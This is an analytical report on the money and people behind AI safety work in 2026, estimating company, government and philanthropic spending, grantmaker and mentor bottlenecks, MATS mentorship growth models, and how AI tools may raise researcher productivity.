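In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stricter safeguards for its strongest models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the monitored work, though the amount varies a lot with the task. Detectors that need little compute check the model's internal activity as it runs and pass suspicious cases to AI agents for review. The 20% figure is unrelated to the earlier 20% pledge. Xataka's *Qué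 significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that OpenAI is not giving 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment.

The share of the company's total compute depends on how much of its work it monitors. If m is the monitored fraction before monitoring begins, monitoring takes

0.2m / (1 + 0.2m)

of the new total. With a quarter of the work under monitoring, that is 4.8%, and with a tenth it is 2%. OpenAI has not published m. Monitoring is also an operating cost rather than research, and it will grow with the use of the models even if the safety team stays the same size.

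Headcounts give a rough estimate of the spending on people and their experiments:

internal spending = safety staff × cost per person

The middle estimate of company safety staff is 373, Glass.ai's count at four companies. The low estimate is 105, McAleese's count at three of them. The high estimate is 483, which adds 1% of the four companies' 11,000 employees to Glass.ai's count in case some safety staff have uninformative job titles. The assumed annual cost per person, including pay, overheads and compute, is $1 million, with a range from $500,000 to $3 million. Farquhar used $300,000 for 2017, when salaries and experiments cost much less, and the two government institutes cost a little over $1 million per counted employee.

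| | Staff | Cost per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 105 | $0.5m | $53m |
| Middle | 373 | $1m | $373m |
| High | 483 | $3m | $1,449m |

Like McAleese's 2022 range, these extremes assume that every error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the same square-root formula applies, but with distances measured in logarithms because the inputs are multiplied. The downward distance is √(ln²(373/105) + ln²(2)) = 1.44, a factor of 4.2. The upward distance is √(ln²(483/373) + ln²(3)) = 1.13, a factor of 3.1. This narrows the range to about $90 million to $1.15 billion.

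Most of the uncertainty at the low end of the range comes from how safety staff are defined, while nearly all of it at the high end comes from compute. The companies could greatly narrow the range by publishing how much compute their safety teams used in one year.

### All the money together, and its share of AI investment

A rough total for 2026 requires converting every source to the same currency and period. The British budget year starts in April, so the figure for calendar 2026 is a quarter of the £66 million for 2025–26 plus three-quarters of the £60 million for 2026–27, or £61.5 million ($82 million). Adding CAISI's $11 million and the European and Chinese estimates brings the total to between $106 million and $165 million. The Alignment Project, excluding OpenAI's share, could add up to $29 million, though some of that comes from donors. The total excludes the extra £120 million for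 AISI because its dates are not yet known.

| $ million, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | 600 | 1,852 | 1,852 |
| Governments | 106 | 150 | 194 |
| Company grants and donated compute | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| Internal company spending | 90 | 373 | 1,150 |
| Total | 809 | 2,399 | 3,220 |

The low figure for philanthropy counts only confirmed grants. The company grants row has $12.5 million from OpenAI and Mercor, plus about $11 million for the part of NVIDIA's first year that falls in 2026. The table counts philanthropy as commitments and government funding as annual budgets, so it overstates how much of 2026's work donors funded.

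On the middle figures, internal company spending is more than twice the government total and about a fifth of the philanthropic total. Including it lowers Coefficient Giving's share of the money from 54% to 42% and makes growth look slower. Philanthropy alone is set to rise by 227% from 2025 to 2026. If internal company spending rose by a third, from $280 million to $373 million, the two together would rise by 163%.

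Total investment in AI is hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the figure depends on the definition. Some totals can include an investor's payment to an AI company, the company's payment to a cloud provider and the provider's purchase of chips. This can count the same money more than once, as can happen when one grant appears in two funders' accounts. The middle estimate of safety funding, $2.4 billion, is about 1% of AI investment if the total is $250 billion and 0.3% if it is $750 billion. The full range is 0.1% to 1.3%.

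Olson called the companies' investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Glass.ai found that 3.4% of staff work on safety, but safety's share of spending is probably smaller, because data centres cost far more than salaries.

The ratio is much higher in Britain's public spending. The £240 million for AISI was 12% of the £2 billion that the 2025 settlement gave the government's AI plan. The UK government also reports that UKRI will put £1.6 billion into AI over four years. Some of that is work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, so adding it to the £2 billion could count the same money twice. Even if the two don't overlap at all, AISI's share is about 7%, several times the worldwide share.

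## Judging how fast money becomes researchers

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety rose 109% in 2025 and were on track to rise at least another 185% in 2026. Published headcounts suggest that the field grew 20% to 40% a year. On those figures, most of the new money does not seem to be producing researchers.

Timing explains some of the gap. McAleese's latest count is from September 2025, and if 2026 goes to plan, at least two-thirds of the roughly $1.5 billion that Coefficient Giving committed over three years will have come after that count. Philanthropy also funds only part of the field. Companies and governments employ 255 of the 1,093 people in McAleese's published rows, so if they hired nobody and every other organisation doubled its staff, the field would grow by 77%.

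The rest of the gap depends on how long a grant takes to produce a working researcher and how much of the grant pays for other things.

### Delays between a grant and a new researcher

Before a grant adds anyone to the headcount, a funder has to review the proposal, someone has to found an organisation or expand an existing one, and that organisation has to recruit. Some recruits also need training.

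| Step | Short | Long | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant review | 12 days | 12 months | A fast approval in 2026; the wait when no grantmaker is free |
| Founding or expansion | 1 month | 6 months | Assumed |
| Recruitment | 2 months | 8 months | Assumed |
| Training | none | 15 months | An experienced recruit; a MATS fellowship with a full extension |
| Total | about 3.5 months | 41 months | |

Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Quick approval removes only the first delay, because the institute still has to persuade mathematicians to join.

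The 12-month figure comes from Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, who wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that when the funder hires one fewer grantmaker, the money that person would have moved usually waits another year. Waiting can also lose researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

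Few grants will take as long as 41 months, because the steps overlap. A group can advertise posts while it waits for a decision, and a fellow who finishes training the week a grant arrives can start almost at once. A year is a reasonable middle assumption, but funders could measure the delay instead by recording when each grantee applied, when the money arrived and when the people it funds started work.

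A one-year delay changes which headcount to compare with which grants. If Coefficient Giving's grants last two years each, its commitments made $260 million available for work in 2025 and $676 million in 2026. With the delay, those sums pay for work in 2026 and 2027. A count at the end of 2026 would therefore mostly reflect grant decisions from 2024 and 2025, and the effect of the billion dollars committed this year would first be visible in late 2027.

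### Grantmakers

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, which is $31 million to $62 million per grantmaker. Muehlhauser expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. By that standard, current grantmakers can just about handle this year's money, but if giving doubled, funders would need roughly 20 to 60 more grantmakers.

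Funders have trouble hiring staff. Coefficient Giving routinely hires fewer people in a round than it planned, and it extended a May 2026 deadline because too few people had applied. Other major funders told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity limits their giving too. These sources have an interest in the matter, since Muehlhauser was advertising jobs and Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, but a funder gains little from exaggerating its inability to spend.

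Commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that the shortage was so severe. One divided an extrapolated workforce of 1,400 by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations each, which seems a light load. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that much of the work is bringing new people and groups into the field, so the number already working in it is the wrong measure of demand. This answers the objection well for new organisations but less well for renewals, some of which the funder completes very quickly.

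The blogger Scott Alexander named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why they had not received it. He noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other donors, some could spend more only on work below Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting in its queue. He also expected most of the new staff time to go into strategy and into finding founders for missing projects, which takes far longer than judging applications.

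The disagreement is largely about standards. A funder that accepted a month's investigation and a lower expected return could distribute money faster with the same staff. The claim that staff time is the limit therefore applies to the funder's current standard of review.

Grantmaking teams can also grow quickly. In one year, Longview went from 4 grantmakers to 10 and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. These increases of 150% and 200% are close to the expected growth in Coefficient Giving's commitments, so the number of grantmakers at these two funders may be growing about as fast as the money.

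### Operations staff, generalists and founders

Between 2,000 and 2,500 people may finish research fellowships in 2026, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found few programmes that train generalists, the people who run projects, recruit staff and organise training. Senior operations staff are especially scarce. An organisation can hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field, but it usually wants a head of operations who already understands AI safety. The candidates tend to be committed people with little experience or experienced managers with little commitment to the subject. Without someone to run payroll, recruitment and management systems, a group may be unable to add researchers even when it has money for their salaries. (Organisations also lack senior researchers who can supervise juniors.)

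Generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, and employers find almost none of them suitable. Several readers blamed the employers. One argued that an organisation that turns down even one qualified applicant for a critical job is not short of talent. Żurek said that people with field-building experience exist elsewhere but are very hard to find. Another reader disagreed, pointing out that tens of thousands of people do such work in environmental, labour, religious and other movements.

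An employer could test this by hiring experienced outsiders for some posts and people from the field for similar ones, then comparing their performance after a year. If the outsiders did as well, much of the shortage would come from the entry requirements, and relaxing them would be cheaper than building new training programmes.

The evidence for a shortage of founders is weaker. Żurek found no solid data on it and guessed that people start a few dozen AI safety organisations a year at most. Muehlhauser calls founders another limit, and says his team wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. He says grantmakers can partly overcome the shortage by spending more time searching, often outside their own networks. Coefficient Giving has since launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and it expects many of them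 to come from frontier AI companies. A safety researcher who leaves a company to start a non-profit adds to the non-profit workforce but not to the field's total.

### How budgets grow without new staff

A budget equals the number of staff multiplied by the cost per person, so

growth in staff = (1 + growth in budget) / (1 + growth in cost per person) − 1

Suppose a lab employs 20 people on $5 million a year, or $250,000 each, and a new grant doubles its budget. The lab raises salaries to compete with AI companies and buys more computing power, increasing its cost per person to $400,000. It can now employ 25 people, 25% more than before.

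Coefficient Giving asks its strongest grantees to consider larger compute budgets and higher salaries, both of which raise the cost per person. Extra compute may also make each researcher more productive, which a headcount doesn't measure. But higher cost per person is unlikely to explain the whole gap between funding growth and staff growth. If Coefficient Giving's grants last two years, the money available from it rises 160% between 2025 and 2026, and the cost per person would have to rise 86% in that year to hold staff growth at 40%.

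Longer grants widen the gap too, because commitments count a three-year award in full in its first year.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation founded in 2022, is one of the few grantees to have published both a starting headcount and a target. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments made during 2025 and a plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. Dividing the money by the 15 extra researchers gives $2 million each, which greatly overstates the cost of a recruit because the money also pays for existing work, a new governance team, programmes for more than 20 fellows a year and an additional annual workshop. At an assumed $500,000 a year per researcher, a team of 30 would cost $15 million a year, so $30 million would last two years with nothing left for the other plans.

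The announcement came in January 2026, so even if FAR.AI meets its target, many of its new researchers will start a year or more after the funders made their commitments. Fifteen researchers would add 2.5% to McAleese's technical total. FAR.AI's staff list in January 2027 will show whether it doubled in size.

For Epoch AI, the comparison is looser. Coefficient Giving describes Epoch as "roughly tripling its capacity", and the funder's support rises to at least 2.7 times the earlier annual average. These similar increases would suggest that the cost per unit of capacity has hardly changed. But capacity can include contractors, computing power and paid data collection, so Epoch may not have tripled its staff.

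Kairos, which supports university groups, had three employees until the spring of 2026. Its $50 million over two years would pay 100 people $250,000 a year each. Much of the money will presumably go to the programmes and groups it supports, so any resulting researchers will appear years later at other organisations.

### Funding before the need, and the Anthropic listing

Coefficient Giving argues for funding organisations before they can use money most efficiently. It expects new donors to arrive and thinks organisations need time to plan and hire, so a dollar received today is worth more than one received in two years. If a ten-person group can at most double each year without breaking down, it could reach 40 people in two years by starting now. At $500,000 a person, it could then use $20 million a year. If it waited two years to start, it would still have ten people and could use $5 million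 a year.

The expected new donors are mainly people with shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others can still acquire. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the stock opened at $111.50 and then fell to around $99.

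| Possible source of gifts | Estimated value | Share price used |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $80 billion | about $95 |
| Pledges by employees | $23 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Company matching of those pledges | $53 billion | TechCrunch's estimate |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | $83 |

The first three figures come from UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which takes them from TechCrunch, and the fourth comes from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Some of the co-founders' gifts may already be in the employee pledges, so adding the rows together could count them twice. Anthropic matches gifts at three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones.

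Only part of this money will reach AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million for research on AI's effects on workers, which most definitions of AI safety would exclude. Employees choose their own causes, but if a tenth of their $76 billion in pledges and matching went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $760 million a year, about three-quarters of what Coefficient Giving plans to commit in 2026. A 50% fall in the share price would halve that amount.

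The money will also arrive slowly. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until about mid-May 2027, and the co-founders must wait up to a year. Employees other than founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Donors may put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which they recommend grants later, sometimes after several years. If a gift takes a year to produce a working researcher, shares that staff donate in May 2027 would start to affect headcounts in mid-2028.

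Giving can take longer than donors expect, as it did at OpenAI. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes how OpenAI staff waited for permission to give away shares they already owned. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) notes that OpenAI is reportedly considering a listing in 2027, so its employees' larger gifts could come a year or more after those from Anthropic employees.

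Forecasts of giving to all causes are larger and less certain. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $37–100 billion a year from Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation. One per cent of that would be $370 million to $1 billion. In an Associated Press story that KSL republished, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes, although he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

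Early funding is worthwhile only if later money arrives. If a group expands to 40 people expecting Anthropic gifts and receives none, it has to lay people off or ask its existing funder to cover the difference. Coefficient Giving partly avoids this risk because it thinks AI could become dangerous within a few years and wants much of the work done now, regardless of what new donors do.

### Objections to growing quickly

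The main worry about rapid growth is that quality will fall. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that grantmaking teams growing faster than Longview's might not maintain their standards, but calls this a guess that no foundation has confirmed. Inexperienced reviewers with large budgets could approve weak projects, and new organisations with few experienced managers could hire badly.

Once a funder has supported the proposals it likes best, it also has to choose from those that other funders have already rejected, some of them for good reasons. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret particular grants, including harmful ones for advocacy that caused a political backlash and for poor research that discredited a promising approach. In a discussion of Muehlhauser's post, one reader cited Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI as a large grant that looks bad in hindsight.

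In his reply to Alexander, Muehlhauser said he knows of private information that makes him doubt some recent Survival and Flourishing Fund grants, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same choices. If he is right, slower review has value that a count of dollars moved doesn't measure. Supporters of speed can answer that a strong project that never starts is also a loss, and that nobody sees it.

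Neither side has published a comparison of outcomes. A funder could make one by having independent reviewers score projects two years after approval, without telling them when or how quickly the funder approved each one. The useful comparison is between borderline grants approved before and after the spring 2026 changes. Comparing all fast approvals with all slow ones would be unfair, because Coefficient Giving handles grants that are clearly good enough the fastest. If the later borderline grants scored much lower, faster spending would be increasing headcount but producing weaker work.

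### What to watch

Four indicators can help to show whether organisations lack money or lack people and the capacity to use it.

| Indicator | How to measure it | Money is short | People are short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfilled vacancies | Open posts as a share of open posts plus staff | Few open posts | Many, often advertised again |
| Time to hire | Share of posts filled within 90 days | High | Low |
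| Unspent reserves | Months of spending in hand, compared with the plan | At or below plan | Above plan |
| Grant rejection rate | Rejections as a share of decisions, with the reason for each | Good proposals fail for lack of money | Weak proposals fail, or good ones wait for review |

The average time to hire can be misleading because it leaves out unfilled posts. If an organisation fills six of ten posts after 60 days and the other four are still open after 200, its average is 60 days. The share of all posts filled within 90 days, which is 60% in this example, takes the unfilled posts into account.

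Large reserves are normal just after a multi-year grant, so an analyst should compare them with the spending plan. Suppose a group receives $10 million for two years and plans to spend half in the first, but spends only $3 million because it cannot find staff. It ends the year with $7 million, enough for 28 months at its current rate, instead of the 12 months of funding it had planned to have left.

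Rejection rates are the hardest measure to interpret. Coefficient Giving closed an open request for AI governance proposals so that its staff could work on projects they develop themselves, which could lower its rejection rate without making any proposal easier to fund. If funders recorded their reasons for rejection, they could separate proposals that fell below their standard from those they had no time for. Only rejections for lack of time are evidence that more grantmakers would produce more researchers.

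## Testing whether mentorship makes growth compound

AI safety organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise juniors. They can recruit such people from other fields or train their own. Training could make the field's growth compound, because someone who learns research from a mentor this year may be mentoring newcomers by 2029. If each generation of mentors trains a larger one, the number of mentors grows exponentially as long as enough newcomers want to join.

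### A model of mentors who train mentors

Suppose each mentor trains m people a year, a share c of those people become mentors after t years, and a share a of mentors leaves each year. If the number of mentors grows at a steady rate r, then t years ago there were only e^(−rt) times as many as now. Those earlier mentors trained the people who are becoming mentors today, so

r = m·c·e^(−rt) − a

Since r appears on both sides, the easiest way to solve the equation is to guess. Take m = 1, c = 0.2, t = 3 and a = 0.05, which are illustrative values rather than measurements. A guess of 0.10 for r makes the right-hand side 0.2 × 0.741 − 0.05 = 0.098, so the answer is very slightly lower, about 10% a year. If each mentor trains two people a year instead of one, r is about 18%. (These are continuous rates. Over a full year, 18% compounds to 20%.)

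The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Growth if halved | Growth if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trained per mentor per year (m) | 1 | 4% | 18% |
| Share who become mentors (c) | 0.2 | 4% | 18% |
| Years before they mentor (t) | 3 | 12% | 8% |
| Share of mentors leaving each year (a) | 0.05 | 12% | 6% |

The first two inputs matter most, and they affect growth only through their product. A programme that doubles its intake produces no more mentors if the share of its graduates who go on to mentor falls by half.

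The delay matters much more if newcomers need supervision the whole time. A mentor who can supervise three people at once, each for three years, trains one person a year on average. If 18 months were enough, she would train two a year and her trainees would start mentoring sooner, which would raise growth from 10% to 23%.

With the starting values, a mentor stays for 20 years on average and trains 20 people, four of whom become mentors. The number of mentors grows as long as each one produces more than one successor. If c fell from 0.2 to 0.05, each mentor would produce exactly one and growth would stop.

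Growth levels off when one of the inputs changes. Suppose funders will pay for at most 500 training places a year. Once there are more than 500 mentors, adding more doesn't increase the number of trainees, and the 500 places produce 100 new mentors a year. The total then approaches 100/0.05 = 2,000, when each mentor trains an average of one person every four years. Because of the three-year delay, the number of mentors would keep growing at the old rate for three years after the number of places stopped rising.

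A shortage of senior posts has the same effect. For example, if a professor supervises eight doctoral students over her career and the number of professorships stays constant, only one of the eight can succeed her, however good the others are. The value of c therefore depends on the number of senior jobs as well as the quality of the training.

### Mentors at MATS

MATS has the best public data on mentor numbers. The figures below come from its reports on summer 2023, winter 2023–24 and summer 2025, and from MATS's *Summer 2026*.

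| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The model assumes that trainees increase in proportion to mentors. At MATS, mentors increased nearly sevenfold in three years while fellows only doubled, so something other than the number of mentors was limiting the number of fellows.

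Part of the fall in the ratio comes from how MATS counts mentors. In summer 2026, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other groups shared one large stream, in which each project had a primary mentor and some also had co-mentors. MATS counts a co-mentor who attends a few meetings the same as someone who supervises three fellows alone. Hours of mentoring would be a better unit. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, for example, meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three.

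Over its first four years, MATS supported 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors. That is at most 4.5 fellows per mentor, or 1.1 a year if every mentor had been active throughout. Most were not, so m is probably higher for an active mentor. A mentor who took 1.2 fellows in each of the three cohorts MATS now runs each year would train 3.6 a year. With the other inputs unchanged, the model gives growth of 12% for m = 1.2 and 27% for m = 3.6. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical researchers, 21% a year, lies within that range, but the match is weak evidence because c is a guess.

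A few mentors are also much more active than the average. According to an 80,000 Hours interview, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, mentored about 50 people in four years. By the time MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, he had worked with about 60 of its fellows, equal to roughly one in seven of the 446. If he stopped, MATS would lose far more mentoring than if an average mentor left.

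### Plentiful mentors or a higher standard

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of applicants for winter 2026. The number of mentors can still rise while the acceptance rate falls, if applications grow fast enough. MATS received 87 mentor applications for winter 2024–25, and *AI safety undervalues founders* reported that applications were growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, MATS would have received about 190 applications for winter 2026, and accepting 27% would give about 50 mentors, more than three times as many as in summer 2023.

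There is direct evidence that willing mentors were plentiful in winter 2024–25. The 87 mentor applicants wanted a total of 223 fellows, and MATS had about 80 places. For winter 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing power. At those rates, supporting the other 143 fellows would cost about $6.2 million before housing, travel and staff.

Willing mentors are not necessarily good ones, so MATS asked 12 outside advisers to rate the applicants. It generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, plus some between 5 and 7 who worked in neglected areas. But MATS chose those cut-offs partly to fit the number of fellows it wanted. With places for twice as many fellows, it could have accepted mentors with lower scores, and its acceptance rate would have risen even with the same applicants. A falling acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of a higher standard.

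MATS could check whether the supply of good mentors has grown by mixing old and new mentor applications, removing the dates and asking the same advisers to rate them all. If the number scoring 7 or more has risen over time, there are more good mentors. If only the number of low scores has risen, MATS is mostly turning away more weak applicants. Advisers would recognise some well-known names, so the comparison would work best for less established researchers.

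Standards for mentors also differ between programmes. SPAR, the part-time remote programme, typically wants mentors with the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, and they can give as little as two hours a week, so someone could start mentoring there soon after finishing a fellowship. SPAR offered more than 80 projects in autumn 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous round, and more than 130 in spring 2026, a further increase of about 50%.

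Adding up the mentors at different programmes would count some people several times. According to his MATS biography, the biosecurity scientist Gary Abel has mentored for MATS, SPAR, ERA and a programme run by Coefficient Giving. An analyst would need to match names across programmes before using these numbers to estimate the total supply of mentors.

### Why employers still report a shortage

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and concluded that technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise all the talented juniors entering the field. Even when an organisation has enough money, each senior researcher can supervise only so many people before the quality falls. Organisations therefore hire people who can work almost independently from the start.

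Fellowships can have more mentors than they need while employers have too few supervisors, because supervising an employee takes much more time than mentoring a fellow. Mentoring a fellow for an hour a week over 12 weeks takes 12 hours. Supervising a junior employee for two hours a week over three years, at 46 working weeks a year, takes 276 hours. Mentoring a cohort of 120 fellows takes 1,440 hours, enough to supervise about 16 junior employees for a year.

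This affects c because even if a fellowship finds mentors for more trainees, few graduates will gain the experience they need to supervise others if employers can't supervise them. The interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can do research independently or does well only under close supervision. Employers mostly wanted people who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing research agenda, and training more such people will not necessarily produce mentors who can set an agenda. Some expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work, which could remove jobs in which people now gain experience.

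MATS chose the organisations for the study from its own knowledge of the field, interviewed few people in governance, and describes its findings as impressions rather than quantitative results. It also trains juniors and asks readers for donations, so it stands to gain from the finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring. Its finding that employers can't absorb the juniors already arriving is more credible because it is awkward for a programme that trains them.

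Some interviewees said that internal limits on headcount slowed hiring at several larger organisations. These organisations had the capacity to supervise more people, so more mentors would not have helped.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also concludes that mentors are scarce, but it relies heavily on posts by MATS and Ryan Kidd, so it is only partly independent evidence. A better test would be to ask 50 employers how many juniors each senior researcher supervises, how many more they could take, and what would happen if funders paid for two extra junior positions. An employer that would fill those positions without hiring another senior researcher is short of money rather than supervisors.

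### Research managers

Research managers could let each mentor train more people. At MATS, they meet most fellows and mentors every week, track projects, help with obstacles and assist with grant applications. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so organisations could recruit from a wider group than they do for mentors. However, the same review found managers particularly hard to hire.

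Rocket and colleagues surveyed mentors after the winter 2023–24 programme. The median mentor estimated that research management helped them accomplish 10% more and gave them four more productive hours, and valued the service at $3,000. The survey had no comparison group. If the 10% gain let each mentor take on 10% more trainees, the model's growth rate would rise from 9.9% to 10.9%.

That assumption may be too generous, because a mentor could spend the saved time on her own research. MATS could test it by offering extra research management to a randomly chosen half of the mentors who want it, then comparing how many fellows each group accepts in the next round and how independent reviewers rate the fellows' work. If the mentors with extra help took more fellows and the work was rated as highly, m would have risen.

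The extension after the main MATS programme already uses a similar division of labour. In the spring 2024 extension, MATS continued to provide research management, while mentors usually met fellows less often than before. Comparing projects with different amounts of mentor time would be an easy first study, although mentors may give more time to the projects that need it most.

### Former fellows who now mentor

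The direct test of compounding is whether people who were mentored later mentor others, and MATS has clear examples. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic mentored Marius Hobbhahn in winter 2022–23 and Nina Panickssery in summer 2023. Hobbhahn now heads Apollo Research and has mentored at MATS. According to MATS, Panickssery joined Anthropic and has mentored several SPAR and MATS cohorts. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute and has mentored at LASR Labs.

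MATS presents these people as success stories, so they show that the chain exists but not how common it is. Its published totals don't show this either, because they are compatible with former fellows making up about a third of the mentors or almost all of them. About 157 people had completed the programme by the end of summer 2023. If a fifth of them became mentors three years later, they would make up 31 of the 100 mentors in summer 2026. If the delay were only one year, a fifth of the 446 fellows up to summer 2025 would make up 89.

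Mentors' biographies are more informative. MATS lists ten mentors together, including a protein chemist at Oxford, the co-founder of a biotech start-up and the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus. None of them mentions having been a MATS fellow. Most of the ten work on biosecurity, which is a new subject for the programme, so there are probably fewer former fellows among them than among the interpretability mentors.

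Measuring c properly requires matching names:

1. List everyone who completed each programme, with the date.
2. List the mentors at MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal and similar programmes for every later round.
3. Ask graduates whether they supervise anyone at work, since most supervision happens outside fellowships.
4. For each group of graduates, calculate the share who had mentored one, two and three years after finishing.

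The last step keeps recent graduates from lowering c. Suppose 24 of the first 157 fellows had become mentors within three years, and 45 of all 446 fellows had become mentors to date. The first 157 fellows give c = 15%. All 446 give 10%, but only because many of them have not yet had three years to become mentors.

An analyst could start from the profiles in Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and add the date each person first mentored. LinkedIn profiles often omit short mentoring roles, so the analyst would also need the programmes' own mentor lists. The Mathematics Genealogy Project is a similar record for mathematics doctorates, listing each person's supervisor and students.

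Even a good estimate of c could overstate what the programmes contributed. In winter 2023–24, 10% of MATS fellows already had a doctorate, and some of them might have supervised safety researchers without the fellowship. The near-miss comparison Thomas-Walters proposed for careers would work here too. If 15% of the people MATS narrowly accepted became mentors, compared with 10% of those it narrowly rejected, the programme's contribution to c would be about 5 percentage points.

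### Separating compounding from outside interest and money

New mentors also come from outside the training programmes. A professor may turn to safety research, or a company may allow its engineers to mentor. SPAR has recruited mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. If the number of these arrivals grows at its own rate g, the number of mentors eventually grows at r or g, whichever is higher.

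If arrivals from outside grow by 25% a year and the model has its starting values, for which r is only 10%, the number of mentors eventually grows by 25% a year too. New mentors each year must then equal 30% of the existing number, 25% for growth and 5% to replace those who leave. Former trainees supply 0.2 × e^(−0.75), or 9.4% of the existing number, which is just under a third of the new mentors. If no trainee ever became a mentor, there would be about 31% fewer mentors, but their number would still grow by 25% a year. Exponential growth in the number of mentors is therefore not evidence that mentorship is causing it.

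The share of new mentors who are former trainees distinguishes growth that compounds through mentorship from growth that depends on outside recruits. If growth came entirely from compounding, that share would be 100%. An analyst can also split one year's growth directly. Suppose a programme starts the year with 100 mentors, eight leave, and 48 join, 18 of them former trainees and 30 from elsewhere. The number of mentors rises by 40%. Without the 30 outsiders it would have risen by 10%, which is the growth that mentorship could sustain on its own.

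Comparing research areas might also help. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor. This could be because interpretability, where Nanda has trained many people, now produces more would-be mentors than the programme can use, or because the subject is fashionable. The first explanation would be more likely if most of those applicants had trained under earlier interpretability mentors.

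Funding complicates every comparison because a large grant raises m by paying for more training places, raises c by paying for more senior posts, and can also attract outsiders. Charts of funding and mentor numbers rising together can't separate these effects. Researchers can separate them by studying a change in the number of training places that has little to do with outside interest.

MATS made such a change when it added a third cohort in autumn 2026. If the cohort has 120 fellows and c and t have their starting values, it will produce about 24 extra mentors around the end of 2029. Outside interest alone would not increase the number of mentors who trained in that cohort. Researchers would need the names of those 24 to find them, since they would be easy to miss in a total of several hundred mentors.

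## Testing whether AI tools multiply safety researchers

Headcount measures research effort well only while the average researcher does about the same amount of work each year. AI systems now write code, run experiments and search the literature, so 600 researchers could achieve more in 2027 than 600 did in 2025, but a count of FTEs would show no change.

Effective labour corrects for this by multiplying the number of people by a productivity factor:

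effective labour = N × q

N is the number of FTEs, and q is a researcher's output with AI tools divided by the same researcher's output without them. At q = 1.5, the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count would do the work of 906. Two years of hiring at 21% a year would multiply the workforce by 1.46, from 604 to 884, so the tools would add slightly more than two years of hiring. But another two years of hiring at that rate would multiply the workforce by 1.46 again, while the tools would provide no further multiplier if q stayed at 1.5.

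The factor depends on what "achieves" means. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the gain on tasks people did before they had AI, the gain on the tasks they choose now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour that would have taken her two days. If the chart matters so little to her project that she would never have built it by hand, she has worked much faster but added little value. An estimate of effective labour requires the gain in value, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

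### Trials and surveys of AI assistance

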